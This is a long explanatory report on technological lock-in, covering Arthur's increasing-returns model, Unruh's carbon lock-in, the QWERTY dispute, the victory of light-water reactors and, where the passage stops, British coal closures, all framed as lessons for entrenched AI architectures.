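# Carbon lock-in and AI architectures: what energy history says about changing a technology before it entrenches

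## What lock-in is and how energy researchers measure it

Carbon lock-in is the tendency of energy systems built around fossil fuels to persist after cheaper or cleaner alternatives have appeared. Once a coal plant has been paid for, it runs for decades. Laws, companies and trades grow up around it, and each makes the next coal plant a little easier to build than an alternative. The management scholar Gregory Unruh described the idea in 2000. Economists had by then been debating the same pattern in typewriters and video recorders for about fifteen years. The idea has since spread well beyond energy. *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency* (Goldstein et al., 2022), for example, points to parallels in water governance and fisheries.

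The same question arises with artificial intelligence. Most leading language models share one design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Companies are now building chips and data centres for it, and people are building careers around it. If a rival design proved safer, people would want to know how hard it would be to switch and when switching would have been easier. In discussions of AI, "value lock-in" usually means that one set of values or rulers becomes permanent, but this report uses "lock-in" for technical designs, which people can still change with effort. Energy researchers have already developed concepts for studying this kind of lock-in and have tried to measure it.

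### Two technologies and a lead of twenty

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave an example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Cars arrive on an island at about the same time, with no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers don't care which side it is, but each has a strong reason to join the majority. For a while there is traffic on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and everyone ends up using it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side by studying the drivers, and afterwards a small reward for using the other side would persuade no one.

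Increasing returns to adoption drive lock-in. Each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, through lower cost, better tools or more trained people. Many technologies lack this property. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. When two such technologies compete, the less widely adopted one becomes the better buy, so they end up sharing the market.

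Arthur turned the island into a model, published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Users arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. There are two equally common types of user. Type R naturally prefers A, and type S naturally prefers B. The model's structure is Arthur's, but the numbers below are illustrative.

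| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 10 + 0.1 for each past adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each past adopter of B |
| S user | 8 + 0.1 for each past adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each past adopter of B |

An S user initially prefers B by 2 units. Each adopter in A's lead reduces that preference by 0.1, so the S user is indifferent when A leads by 20 and chooses A when it leads by more. Until then, A's lead follows a random walk in which each arrival is equally likely to be an R user, who increases the lead by one, or an S user, who reduces it by one. After that, every new user of either type chooses A. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. Arthur showed that one technology must eventually pass this threshold. With these numbers, it takes about 400 arrivals on average, and if the two technologies start level, each is equally likely to win.

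Now suppose that A has won and somebody wants out. An R user who faces a lead of 40 for A will want 6 units to choose B instead (the natural preference of 2, plus 0.1 times 40). An S user will want 2 (the 4 units of A's accumulated advantage, less the natural preference of 2). If the two types arrive alternately, the natural preferences cancel and the average payment is simply 0.1 times the lead. Each paid user also shrinks the lead by one, so the next payment is slightly smaller. Adding these up gives the price of bringing the lead back down to 20:

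| A's lead when the payments begin | Users to pay | Total cost in units of value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 61 |
| 80 | 60 | 303 |
| 120 | 100 | 705 |

The cost grows roughly with the square of A's lead, because a longer lead means paying more people and paying each of them more. Tripling the lead from 40 to 120 multiplies the cost by more than eleven. If payments stopped once A's lead had fallen to 20, A would still win more than nine times in ten. Continuing until B is 20 ahead adds a fairly small cost, about 40 units, because S users now choose B without payment and only R users need to be paid.

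At the start, when neither technology is ahead, slightly more than 2 units will persuade one R user to choose B, which raises B's chance of winning the market from 50% to about 52%. Without it, the same user would have chosen A and cut B's chance to about 48%. At a lead of 60, the same 2 units would not change the choice of any user of either type.

This is why Arthur described the outcome as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". A fixed subsidy works only if it exceeds the gap, and in a locked-in market the gap widens with each new adopter, so a subsidy that is large enough this year can be too small the next. A subsidy that does exceed the gap can tip the whole market and drive out the old technology. Arthur thought that if a government tried to keep two such technologies in balance, such as road and rail, the balance would be precarious. He suggested giving early users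 of an unpopular technology some right to compensation from later ones, or having a public body pay directly for exploring promising technologies that few people had yet chosen.

The model assumes that users have no foresight and that nobody owns either technology, so nobody has a reason to cut prices early in order to win later. It also assumes that returns keep rising forever. Arthur noted that if the gains from adoption run out at some point, both technologies may survive. He expected most ways of generating electricity to show diminishing returns eventually, and so to share the market. This makes the model harder to apply to coal, and something beyond the cost curve of a power plant has to explain why fossil fuels held on so firmly.

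### Unruh's techno-institutional complex

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) set out to explain why firms and households kept passing up energy-saving measures that engineers had found would also save money. A British government study in 1980 identified cost-effective measures that would cut the country's energy intensity by 20%. Ten years later, after the country had made those cuts, another study found that a further 20% could be cut cost-effectively. Many economists argued that the measures must have hidden costs, while others blamed poor information or badly aligned incentives inside firms. Unruh thought both groups were analyzing too small a unit.

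A car, on this view, is one part of a system that also contains roads, traffic lights, filling stations, and the public and private bodies that run them. Unruh called a technology, together with the firms, laws, professions and habits that grew up with it, a techno-institutional complex. It benefits from four kinds of increasing returns. Unit costs fall as producers spread fixed costs over more output. Skills accumulate with experience. As buyers and makers grow confident that the technology will last, it becomes more likely to last. Connected technologies become more valuable as the network around them grows. Governments reinforce the system, often by subsidizing the incumbent, which gives it the income and political standing to keep the subsidies.

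The petrol car is Unruh's main illustration. In 1885 the internal combustion engine looked like the least promising replacement for the horse because it was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electricity. Circumstances helped it. Petrol was a nearly worthless by-product of making kerosene, the closing of public horse troughs cut off steam cars' water supply, and a win in an 1895 race persuaded the manufacturer Ransom Olds to back petrol. Mass production then lowered the price of petrol cars, and their rivals could not catch up. The early accidents fit Arthur's account, to which Unruh added the later roads and filling stations and the institutions behind them.

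Unruh offered a narrative and did not model it formally, so the paper gives reasons to expect inertia but no estimate of its size. Unruh also described lock-in as persistent but not permanent, which leaves open how it ends. In a follow-up two years later, Unruh (2002) argued that a techno-institutional complex is unlikely to create the conditions for its own replacement, and that escape probably requires an outside force.

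That claim is plausible but vague. Unruh's definition includes government in the complex, so a new law could count as an outside force or as the complex changing itself. On a loose enough reading, every escape had an outside cause. The claim becomes useful when it is narrowed to who pushed for the change and whether they had money or standing tied up in the old technology. Those questions can be answered for a reactor programme or a chemical company.

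### Three kinds of lock-in

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a review that Unruh co-wrote, divides lock-in into three types. Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from equipment that burns fuel, and from the pipelines, refineries and street plans that go with it. Institutional lock-in comes from governance and decision-making that shape how people produce and use energy. Behavioural lock-in comes from energy users' habits and norms, such as driving to work.

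For a comparison with AI a slightly different division works better, one that puts trained people in place of consumers' habits.

| Kind of lock-in | What it consists of | Nearest type in Seto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructural | Long-lived equipment, and supporting equipment that is useless without it | Infrastructural and technological |
| Institutional | Rules, contracts and interests | Institutional |
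| Skill | Trained people, tools and routines | Behavioural, but only loosely |

The match in the last row is loose, and the difference matters for policy. A commuter's habit of driving affects how much petrol a country burns, while an engineer's twenty years of work with steam turbines affects what the country can design. The engineer's experience is closer to what Unruh meant by learning and to what other energy researchers call intellectual capital that serves only one technology. People have learned both and would rather not relearn them, but shifting them would require different policies.

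Two of the review's observations apply directly to AI architectures. The first is that many more people have a stake in a technology than operate it. A pipeline emits very little carbon dioxide, but its owner has every reason to lobby for the power plants it supplies, because the pipeline has no other use. The second is that lock-in is not a failure for the people who have such a stake. Seto and colleagues describe it as a commons dilemma, in which what suits each owner may not suit everyone. They use the term "lock-in" neutrally, since good arrangements can become entrenched too.

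The review also claims that the three types reinforce each other, so that trying to loosen one can increase resistance in the others. If that is right, policies that address only one type should tend to disappoint. But these interactions are hard to observe, and the review supports the claim more with argument and example than with measurement.

### Measuring it: the Erickson dimensions

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) is the most explicit attempt to quantify lock-in. Its method is meant to help planners see which investments in a list of technologies would be hardest to undo. The method has four dimensions, and what each one leaves out is also instructive.

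Equipment lifetime is the simplest measure of lock-in. A long-lived plant gives its owner fewer natural chances to replace it than a light bulb does. But lifetime is partly an economic choice, because owners close plants early when they become unprofitable. Erickson et al. therefore did not want to rely on it alone.

Energy researchers use the term committed emissions for the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its normal lifetime. To measure the scale of lock-in, Erickson et al. counted only the excess, comparing what people would install between 2015 and 2030 in two International Energy Agency scenarios, one in which the world carried on as it was and one that limited warming to 2°C. If a country would build two identical coal plants a year in the first scenario and one in the second, it is over-committing one plant's lifetime emissions each year. The result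 depends on the scenarios, as Erickson et al. acknowledge, and it doesn't measure how hard the lock-in would be to reverse.

The financial barrier to replacement is the dimension closest to Arthur's price of escape. It is the carbon price at which an owner would do better to scrap the old equipment and buy the clean alternative. Because the old plant's construction cost is already spent, the owner compares only its running costs, mostly fuel, with the full cost of the replacement. Suppose a coal plant spends $25 on fuel and emits a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour, and a new wind farm has to earn $55 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. The carbon price has to reach $30 a tonne before the coal plant closes, even though the wind farm might easily be cheaper than a *new* coal plant. Erickson et al. also allowed for the alternative getting cheaper. For a coal plant with a forty-year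 life, they assumed twenty years of further progress in wind power, so the barrier they report is the one an owner would face in about 2035.

Another factor is techno-institutional reinforcement, the advantages that a dominant technology gains from subsidies, research budgets, political influence and familiarity. Erickson et al. list indicators that one could in principle collect, such as research spending, campaign contributions and jobs. For their global study they used market share as a proxy, comparing each technology's share in 2030 across the two scenarios. Coal power has 44% of the market in the high-carbon scenario and 23% in the other, which gives it a score of 1.9.

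I think most readers would agree that this is the weakest of the four, yet it is the only one that covers what Unruh cared about. Market share rises with lobbying power and the number of trained engineers, but it also rises when a technology is simply good. A reader can't tell whether a score of 1.9 reflects institutional lock-in, skill lock-in, or popularity.

The assessment found coal to be one of the greatest risks. Coal plants last 45 years on average, account for about three quarters of the over-committed emissions, and would take a carbon price of about $30 a tonne to displace. Seto and colleagues, describing an assessment of the same design, give a figure for coal of up to $100, so the $30 figure is rough. Gas plants needed a price of only about $20. Petrol and diesel cars needed over $1,000, despite their much shorter lives, because a car costs a great deal to replace relative to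 the fuel it burns.

Cars show that a technology can be heavily locked in on one measure and lightly on another. Scrapping them early is very expensive, but most wear out within fifteen years or so anyway. The cheapest time to switch is when a car is bought, so Erickson et al. recommend getting efficient vehicles onto the road in the first place. Coal plants come up for replacement perhaps twice a century, so the cost of closing one early matters far more. On delay in general, Erickson et al. cite an International Energy Agency estimate that continued investment in conventional equipment up to 2020 would make the total investment bill four times larger by 2035.

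### Is inferior lock-in real? The keyboard dispute

The discussion so far has assumed that people get stuck with worse technologies. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have questioned this for much of their careers, focusing on the field's most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the typewriter keyboard as a case of accidental lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys in the 1860s and 1870s so that the typebars would clash less often. The gunmaker Remington bought the manufacturing rights, and by the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival machines without typebars soon appeared. Some used a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main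 makers of these rivals began offering QWERTY too.

Paul David attributes the lock-in of the QWERTY keyboard to touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. From then on, the value of a typewriter depended on how many typists knew its keyboard, and the value of a typist's training depended on how many offices had the matching machine. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn theirs, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. This is the purest case of skill lock-in among the standard examples, because it involved almost no long-lived equipment.

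So far, the story shows only that history mattered. David went further, arguing that the market had settled "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence was a wartime US Navy experiment with the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The gain in typing speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of the typists' return to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis describe their search for a copy of the Navy's keyboard experiment in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and, for general readers, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Libraries and archives had none, but an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont did. In the experiment, fourteen typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen others took extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. The experimenters compared the Dvorak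 group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time, and a later investigator reported that he had run the experiment himself.

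Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists given the same extra practice on QWERTY. Other studies found differences of a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative".

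The critics are mostly right about the keyboard itself. The Navy result was the only evidence that Dvorak's layout is much better than QWERTY, and it doesn't hold up. Strong's test was small and looked at people who already knew QWERTY, so it can't show how much a beginner would gain. But needing a hundred hours of practice just to regain one's old speed is a real switching cost, whichever layout is better. The dispute therefore weakens the claim that QWERTY is inferior, but not the claim that people are stuck with it.

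*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, a past choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, the bad outcome was avoidable because a better option was both known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a market failure, and they consider proven examples in private markets to be "rare or nonexistent".

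Arthur's 1989 paper also includes a simpler table with only one kind of user. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 20 after a hundred adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 but reaches 34. Everyone picks A and ends up worse off than they might have been with B. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that this is a business opportunity, because someone who owns B can pay the early adopters to take it. On the table's figures, about 63 units shared among the first twenty users would be enough to get B established, and each user in a market of a hundred could then be better off by about 14 units. An owner who could capture even a small part of that gain would make the investment. Without an owner, the users could agree among themselves to adopt B, or foresee that it would become more valuable. People in real markets often do foresee this. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year start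 on VHS, but lost because VHS tapes were long enough to hold a film.

There are two replies to this, one from David and one that comes out of the energy cases.

David replied that critics had mistaken the point. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defined path dependence as a property of random processes that cannot shake off their own history, and argued that it implies nothing by itself about efficiency. He thought empirical research would have to determine how much of the economy works this way. This is a fair defence of the concept, though the 1985 article did speak of the wrong system and did rely on the Navy's figures. David had also anticipated the argument that employers would have retrained their typists if the investment were so profitable. A firm that pays for retraining can lose its typists to a competitor, which may be why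 it was the Navy that tried the experiment.

The other reply is that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on an entrepreneur who can move everyone to the better technology and collect part of the gain. Most of the gain from cutting carbon dioxide emissions goes to people around the world who aren't the power plant's customers, many of them not yet born, and an entrepreneur can't charge them. Liebowitz and Margolis were also less confident about law and government, where no one can get rich by selling a better arrangement. So their objection is stronger for products whose faults fall on the buyer, such as keyboards, than for harms that fall on outsiders or choices that governments make, such as the light-water nuclear reactors that Unruh cites as a standard example of lock-in.

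Neither side can easily prove how often inferior technologies become locked in. If technologies improve with use, the loser of an early contest never gets those improvements, and nobody finds out how good it might have been. Arthur thought steam cars might have matched petrol cars given equal development, and cited engineering studies to that effect, but checking would take decades and a great deal of money. We would therefore expect few proven cases whether inferior lock-in is rare or common.

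### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is built into so much else that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the terms of the keyboard dispute, most cases of this kind are second-degree path dependence. The early choice was reasonable given what people knew, so it is hard to blame anyone for it. But people who know that they are ignorant can still pay to keep their options open. David came to think that the right question for policy was whether now is the time to act in a given market.

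Arthur's model gives an idea of what it costs to prevent lock-in. Suppose somebody decides to keep either technology from getting more than 20 users ahead. When A leads by 20 and an R user arrives, it takes a little over 4 units to persuade that user to choose B, and the same is true of S users when B leads by 20. If users arrive in random order, such a payment is needed only about once in every eighty users. By comparison, it would take 705 units to bring down a lead of 120.

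But the subsidies are small compared with the lost benefits of standardising. After a thousand adoptions split evenly between the two technologies, the next R user gets 60 units of value from A, compared with 110 if everyone had chosen A from the start. In this example, keeping two designs alive gives up nearly half the value every year the policy continues. So it makes sense for a limited time, while people find out what the harms are, or where the possible harm is large compared with what everyone gains from using the same technology.

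## Nuclear reactors: how the light-water design won before its rivals were tested

In the 1950s nobody knew which kind of nuclear reactor would make the cheapest electricity, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that controlled American nuclear work, funded experiments on most of the kinds physicists had thought of. By the late 1960s American electricity companies were ordering almost only light-water reactors. Today more than four in five of the world's operating power reactors are of that type.

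The economist Robin Cowan used Arthur's model of competing technologies to explain why light water dominates. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) treats light water as the inferior technology and argues that it won largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines. Cowan's sequence of events has held up well, but the claim that light water is inferior is much harder to support.

### Three ways to run a reactor

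A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and slow neutrons do this far better than fast ones. A material called the moderator slows the neutrons, and a fluid called the coolant carries the heat away. Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, splits easily, and it makes up 0.7% of the natural metal.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | Heat per litre of core |
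|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water (pressurised type) | Ordinary water | The same water | Uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235 | About 100 kW |
| Heavy-water (Canada's CANDU) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | About 12 kW |
| Gas-graphite (first British and French plants) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | About 1 kW |

Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched fuel, and in the 1950s the United States was the only Western country able to sell much of it. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few neutrons but is expensive to make. Graphite also absorbs few neutrons, but gas carries little heat, so a gas-cooled graphite core has to be very large. The last column shows why the Navy wanted light water, and it also matters to the argument about safety.

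### From the submarine to the power station

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactors, initially backed two designs. Westinghouse worked on pressurised water and General Electric on liquid sodium. Westinghouse's land-based prototype started up in Idaho in 1953, and the submarine Nautilus sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium system in a second submarine leaked, and the Navy replaced it with pressurised water. For a submarine this was a sensible choice, since the Navy cared about size and reliability and very little about the price of electricity. It gave the country a group of engineers who had built and run one particular kind of reactor. (AI researchers inherited chips designed for video games in a similar way.)

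In 1953 the government cancelled a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier and asked Rickover's team to turn it into a civilian power station. Washington wanted to show the world a peaceful use of the atom before the Soviet Union did, and only the Navy's design was ready. The 60-megawatt plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. Its electricity cost several times as much as coal power. But Shippingport trained civilian operators, and Rickover's staff published a lot about how the plant worked, so electricity companies could learn about light-water reactors more easily than about any other type.

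Even so, the light-water design did not look certain to win at the time. Britain had opened its first gas-graphite station in 1956, and gas-cooled reactors then seemed likely to dominate, according to an article in the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International.

The AEC meanwhile invited electricity companies to build demonstration plants with federal help. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, list thirteen that companies completed. Eight used light water. These were the other five:

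| Plant | Type | Size | Started | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled, graphite | 75 MW | 1962 | Closed in 1964 after technical failures |
| Piqua, Ohio | Cooled by an oil-like liquid | 11 MW | 1963 | Closed in 1966 after technical failures |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Sodium-cooled, no moderator | About 60 MW | 1963 | Fuel partly melted in 1966; never entered commercial service |
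| Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor | Heavy-water | 17 MW | 1963 | Ran as an experiment until 1967 |
| Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | High-temperature gas-cooled | 40 MW | 1967 | Ran until 1974 |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the alternatives failed in the United States mainly because light water proved cheaper and more reliable in these trials. This is the best argument against Cowan, and it is fair for the sodium and organic-liquid plants. But the heavy-water and gas-cooled plants, whose relatives were the serious competitors abroad, performed roughly as their builders intended. They were also very small. Two of the light-water plants, Dresden and Yankee Rowe, were more than three times the size of Peach Bottom and opened years before it. One of the light-water demonstrations, Pathfinder, never entered commercial service either.

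### The turnkey plants

In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey electricity company a complete light-water plant, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price. Under this kind of contract, called "turnkey", the manufacturer paid for any cost overrun. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. At that point three of the five rival plants had been running for less than a year, and Peach Bottom was still under construction.

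The two companies sold 13 or 14 plants this way before they stopped in mid-1966, and they lost a lot of money on them. But buyers were convinced, and over the next year and a half they ordered 44 more plants without a price guarantee. When the first full-size light-water plants began operating, in 1968 and 1969, American companies had already ordered 70 gigawatts of them. So nobody had tested light water at full size either when buyers committed to it, and they relied on prices that the manufacturers had set to win customers.

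Unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, reactor designs had owners. Two of the owners, General Electric and Westinghouse, had been building reactors for the Navy, and they accepted losses on the turnkey plants to tip the market toward light water. An owner can do this for whatever technology it sells, whether or not it is the better one.

The rush also left the country with suppliers for light-water parts, and with construction and operating crews who knew the design. But it didn't make reactors cheaper. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "reverse learning curve": American plants finished after 1975 took on average more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those finished after 1985 cost more than three times as much. They can't say how far stricter safety rules, larger and more complex designs, or inexperienced buyers were to blame. Since construction costs didn't fall, falling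 costs cannot be what kept rival designs out. Confidence, suppliers and trained people probably mattered more.

General Atomics, the company behind Peach Bottom, did try to compete with light water, and took orders for several large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s. Then growth in electricity demand collapsed, and the customers cancelled every order. The company's one mid-sized plant, Fort St Vrain in Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989, after ten years. The company might have done better had it started later, in a growing market, but the plant's record gave buyers little reason to regret staying with light water.

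### Exports and the French switch

American help abroad also favoured the light-water design. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the nuclear body of six European countries, the United States offered loans of up to $135 million and a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium for plants of American type. The agreement produced only three plants, but they gave European companies their first experience with light-water reactors.

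France had strong reasons to resist the light-water design. Its own gas-graphite reactors ran on natural uranium, which France could supply without American permission, and they produced plutonium for its nuclear weapons. Gabrielle Hecht's *Political Designs* shows that two of the early ones were as political as they were technical. France eventually built nine gas-graphite reactors. But by the late 1960s the state electricity company, EDF, had decided that light water would be cheaper, against the wishes of the atomic energy agency that had developed the French design. President de Gaulle, who had backed the national design, resigned in April 1969, and his successor's government switched to light water that November. EDF ordered its first plants from Framatome, a French company building under licence from Westinghouse.

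The switch to light-water reactors served France well. After the 1973 oil shock, the country built dozens of nearly identical ones, which still supply most of its electricity. Much of that success came from building one design repeatedly, and it's hard to say how a similar run of gas-graphite plants would have done. The switch also shows that a country can abandon a reactor design when it has built only a few, the main customer wants to switch, and the design's political patron has left office.

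### Were the rivals better?

Canada kept using heavy water, and its reactors ranked among the most reliable in the world in the 1970s and 1980s. Operators can refuel them while they are running, but have to shut down a light-water reactor every year or two to refuel it. In 2021 a reactor at Darlington in Ontario completed 1,106 days without stopping, a world record at the time. A British gas-cooled reactor at Heysham had held the record a few years earlier.

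Canada's reactors also had problems. A pressure tube burst at the Pickering station in 1983, and the owner had to replace hundreds of tubes. In 1997 the owner announced that it would close seven older reactors, after a review found serious weaknesses in management and maintenance. Refuelling a reactor while it runs also makes it easier to extract weapons-grade plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

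Britain's experience was more discouraging. Its second-generation gas-cooled reactors turn about 41% of their heat into electricity, compared with about a third for light-water reactors. But the government chose the first one, Dungeness B, in 1965, and it did not produce power until 1983. Several consortia built the fleet to different designs, so nobody got much practice with any of them. When Britain next built a reactor, it chose a light-water design.

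These comparisons do not clearly separate the merits of a reactor design from the experience and skill of its operators. American light-water reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity in the 1970s and early 1980s, and now run at about 90%. That improvement took decades of practice in a large fleet, which no rival ever had. Each rival is also tied to a particular country, so a poor record could reflect the design or the people who managed it. South Korea, which ran heavy-water and light-water plants side by side, got good results from both.

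Safety is no easier to judge. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power. A light-water core packs that heat into a small space and can melt within hours if cooling fails, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. The large mass of graphite in a gas-graphite reactor warms up much more slowly, which is an advantage on paper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, a Korean study, argues that reliance on light water kept engineers from developing safer reactors even after severe accidents. Yet fuel also melted, on a small scale, in French gas-graphite reactors in 1969 and 1980.

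The accident record can't show whether gas-cooled plants are safer than light-water plants. Commercial light-water plants have had those two large accidents in well over ten thousand years of combined operation, while gas-cooled plants have run for fewer than two thousand. If gas-cooled plants were exactly as dangerous, we would expect about a quarter of one large accident in that time, so most likely none, and a clean record would not show that they were safer.

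The history supports the claim that buyers settled on light water before anyone could have known whether it was the best choice, and that their choice then removed most of the chance to find out. It does not establish that light water was "inferior", as Cowan calls it.

### Bringing other designs back

The AEC's basic licensing rules date from 1956. As light-water plants multiplied, officials wrote more requirements with those plants in mind, and a company with a reactor that contained no water had to ask for exemptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses American reactors, acknowledged that these rules "were built around light-water reactor technology" when it issued an alternative, Part 53, in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Part 53 applies to any type of reactor. It is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced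 reactors*).

The old rules had slowed other designs but had not stopped them. Three weeks before it announced Part 53, the NRC (2026) approved construction of Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. It was the first approval of a commercial design other than light water in more than forty years. Construction began in April, and its developer, TerraPower, aims to have the plant in service by 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

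TerraPower's harder problem is the supply chain. Its plant needs fuel enriched well beyond the usual level, and in 2022 the company postponed the plant by at least two years because the only commercial supplier of that fuel was Russian. It is also building a facility dedicated to testing and handling liquid sodium. In August 2026 it picked twelve equipment makers, and in September its main contractor, Bechtel, left the project, as World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reported. TerraPower says the schedule will hold. A light-water developer can buy most of its fuel, equipment and services from existing firms.

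In November the NRC also approved four high-temperature gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the first permit for that type in nearly sixty years. Each fuel particle has its own protective coating, and the designer, X-energy, expects this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for an ordinary plant. But Dow has not decided whether to build, and the plant will need a separate operating licence. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) puts a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and start-up early in the next decade.

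Light-water designs are also still being developed. In September the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, received a permit to build a small reactor that boils ordinary water, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Four very small American test reactors achieved a first chain reaction by 4 July, but the Department of Energy (2026) describes the fourth as a zero-power demonstration, so it generated no electricity.

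A 2025 Cato Institute article predicted that this revival would fail as the last one did. The permits are evidence that regulators will approve designs other than light water, but they don't show whether the new designs can avoid the cost problems that ended the last revival. No American company yet sells electricity from one of the new designs. Other types have done better where governments kept paying for them. Russia has run large sodium-cooled reactors since 1980, and China put a gas-cooled one into commercial operation in 2023.

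### Who could have kept the choice open

The AEC's best opportunity came between about 1957, when Shippingport opened, and 1966, when the ordering rush began. Once companies had ordered 70 gigawatts, a rival would have needed its own suppliers and crews as well as a good reactor.

The recent projects give a rough idea of what it would have cost to test light water's rivals. In 2020 the Department of Energy planned to spend about $3.2 billion over seven years on Natrium and X-energy's reactor, with the companies paying a similar amount. That makes $6.4 billion for two rival designs at commercial scale, or about $5.4 billion in 2010 dollars, though the final cost will probably be higher. Gillespie and colleagues put the AEC's spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972 at $12.7 billion in the same dollars, so building two rivals might have added around two fifths to that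 total. If the first 70 gigawatts of light-water plants cost even $1,000 a kilowatt, buyers spent $70 billion on them, more than ten times the cost of the two rivals.

Money alone would not have been enough, because a full-size rival ordered in 1963 would have opened around 1969, long after most buyers had chosen. Orders would also have had to slow down, and Congress could have slowed them. In 1957 it had capped what plant owners could owe after an accident, and General Electric and Westinghouse had testified that they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. When Congress renewed the cap in 1965, in the middle of the turnkey sales, it could have covered only a limited number of large plants until the first few had run for some years. That would have cost the Treasury almost nothing. But demand for electricity was growing by about 7% a year, and companies that had to wait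 for reactors would mostly have built coal plants.

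## Coal power: how Britain closed its plants and why younger fleets are harder to close

In the 1960s an electricity company that did not order a reactor usually ordered a coal plant. Britain's state electricity board planned ten large coal stations between 1960 and 1964. One of them, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, opened in 1968 and closed on 30 September 2024. It was Britain's last coal plant. As recently as 2012, the country got about 40% of its electricity from coal.

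Light-water reactors kept out rivals that nobody had tried at full size, whereas coal faced proven rivals, first gas and later wind. The difficulty with coal was closing existing plants that could still earn money. Britain did this without paying owners to close. Germany has promised tens of billions of euros for its coal exit, and China and India, whose plants are much younger, are still building more.

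### What a plant has left to emit

A plant's committed emissions are its yearly emissions multiplied by the years it has left. Its yearly emissions are its yearly output multiplied by its emissions per unit of electricity. The most it could produce in a year is its capacity times the hours in a year, and its yearly output is that maximum multiplied by its capacity factor, the share of the maximum it actually produces.

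Ratcliffe had a capacity of 2 gigawatts, so it could produce at most 17.5 million megawatt-hours a year. At that rate it would have emitted about 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, which works out at 0.86 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Few plants run at full capacity all year. At a capacity factor of 53%, the historical average for power plants and heavy industry, Ratcliffe would have produced 9.3 million megawatt-hours and emitted about 8 million tonnes a year, or roughly 320 million tonnes over a forty-year life.

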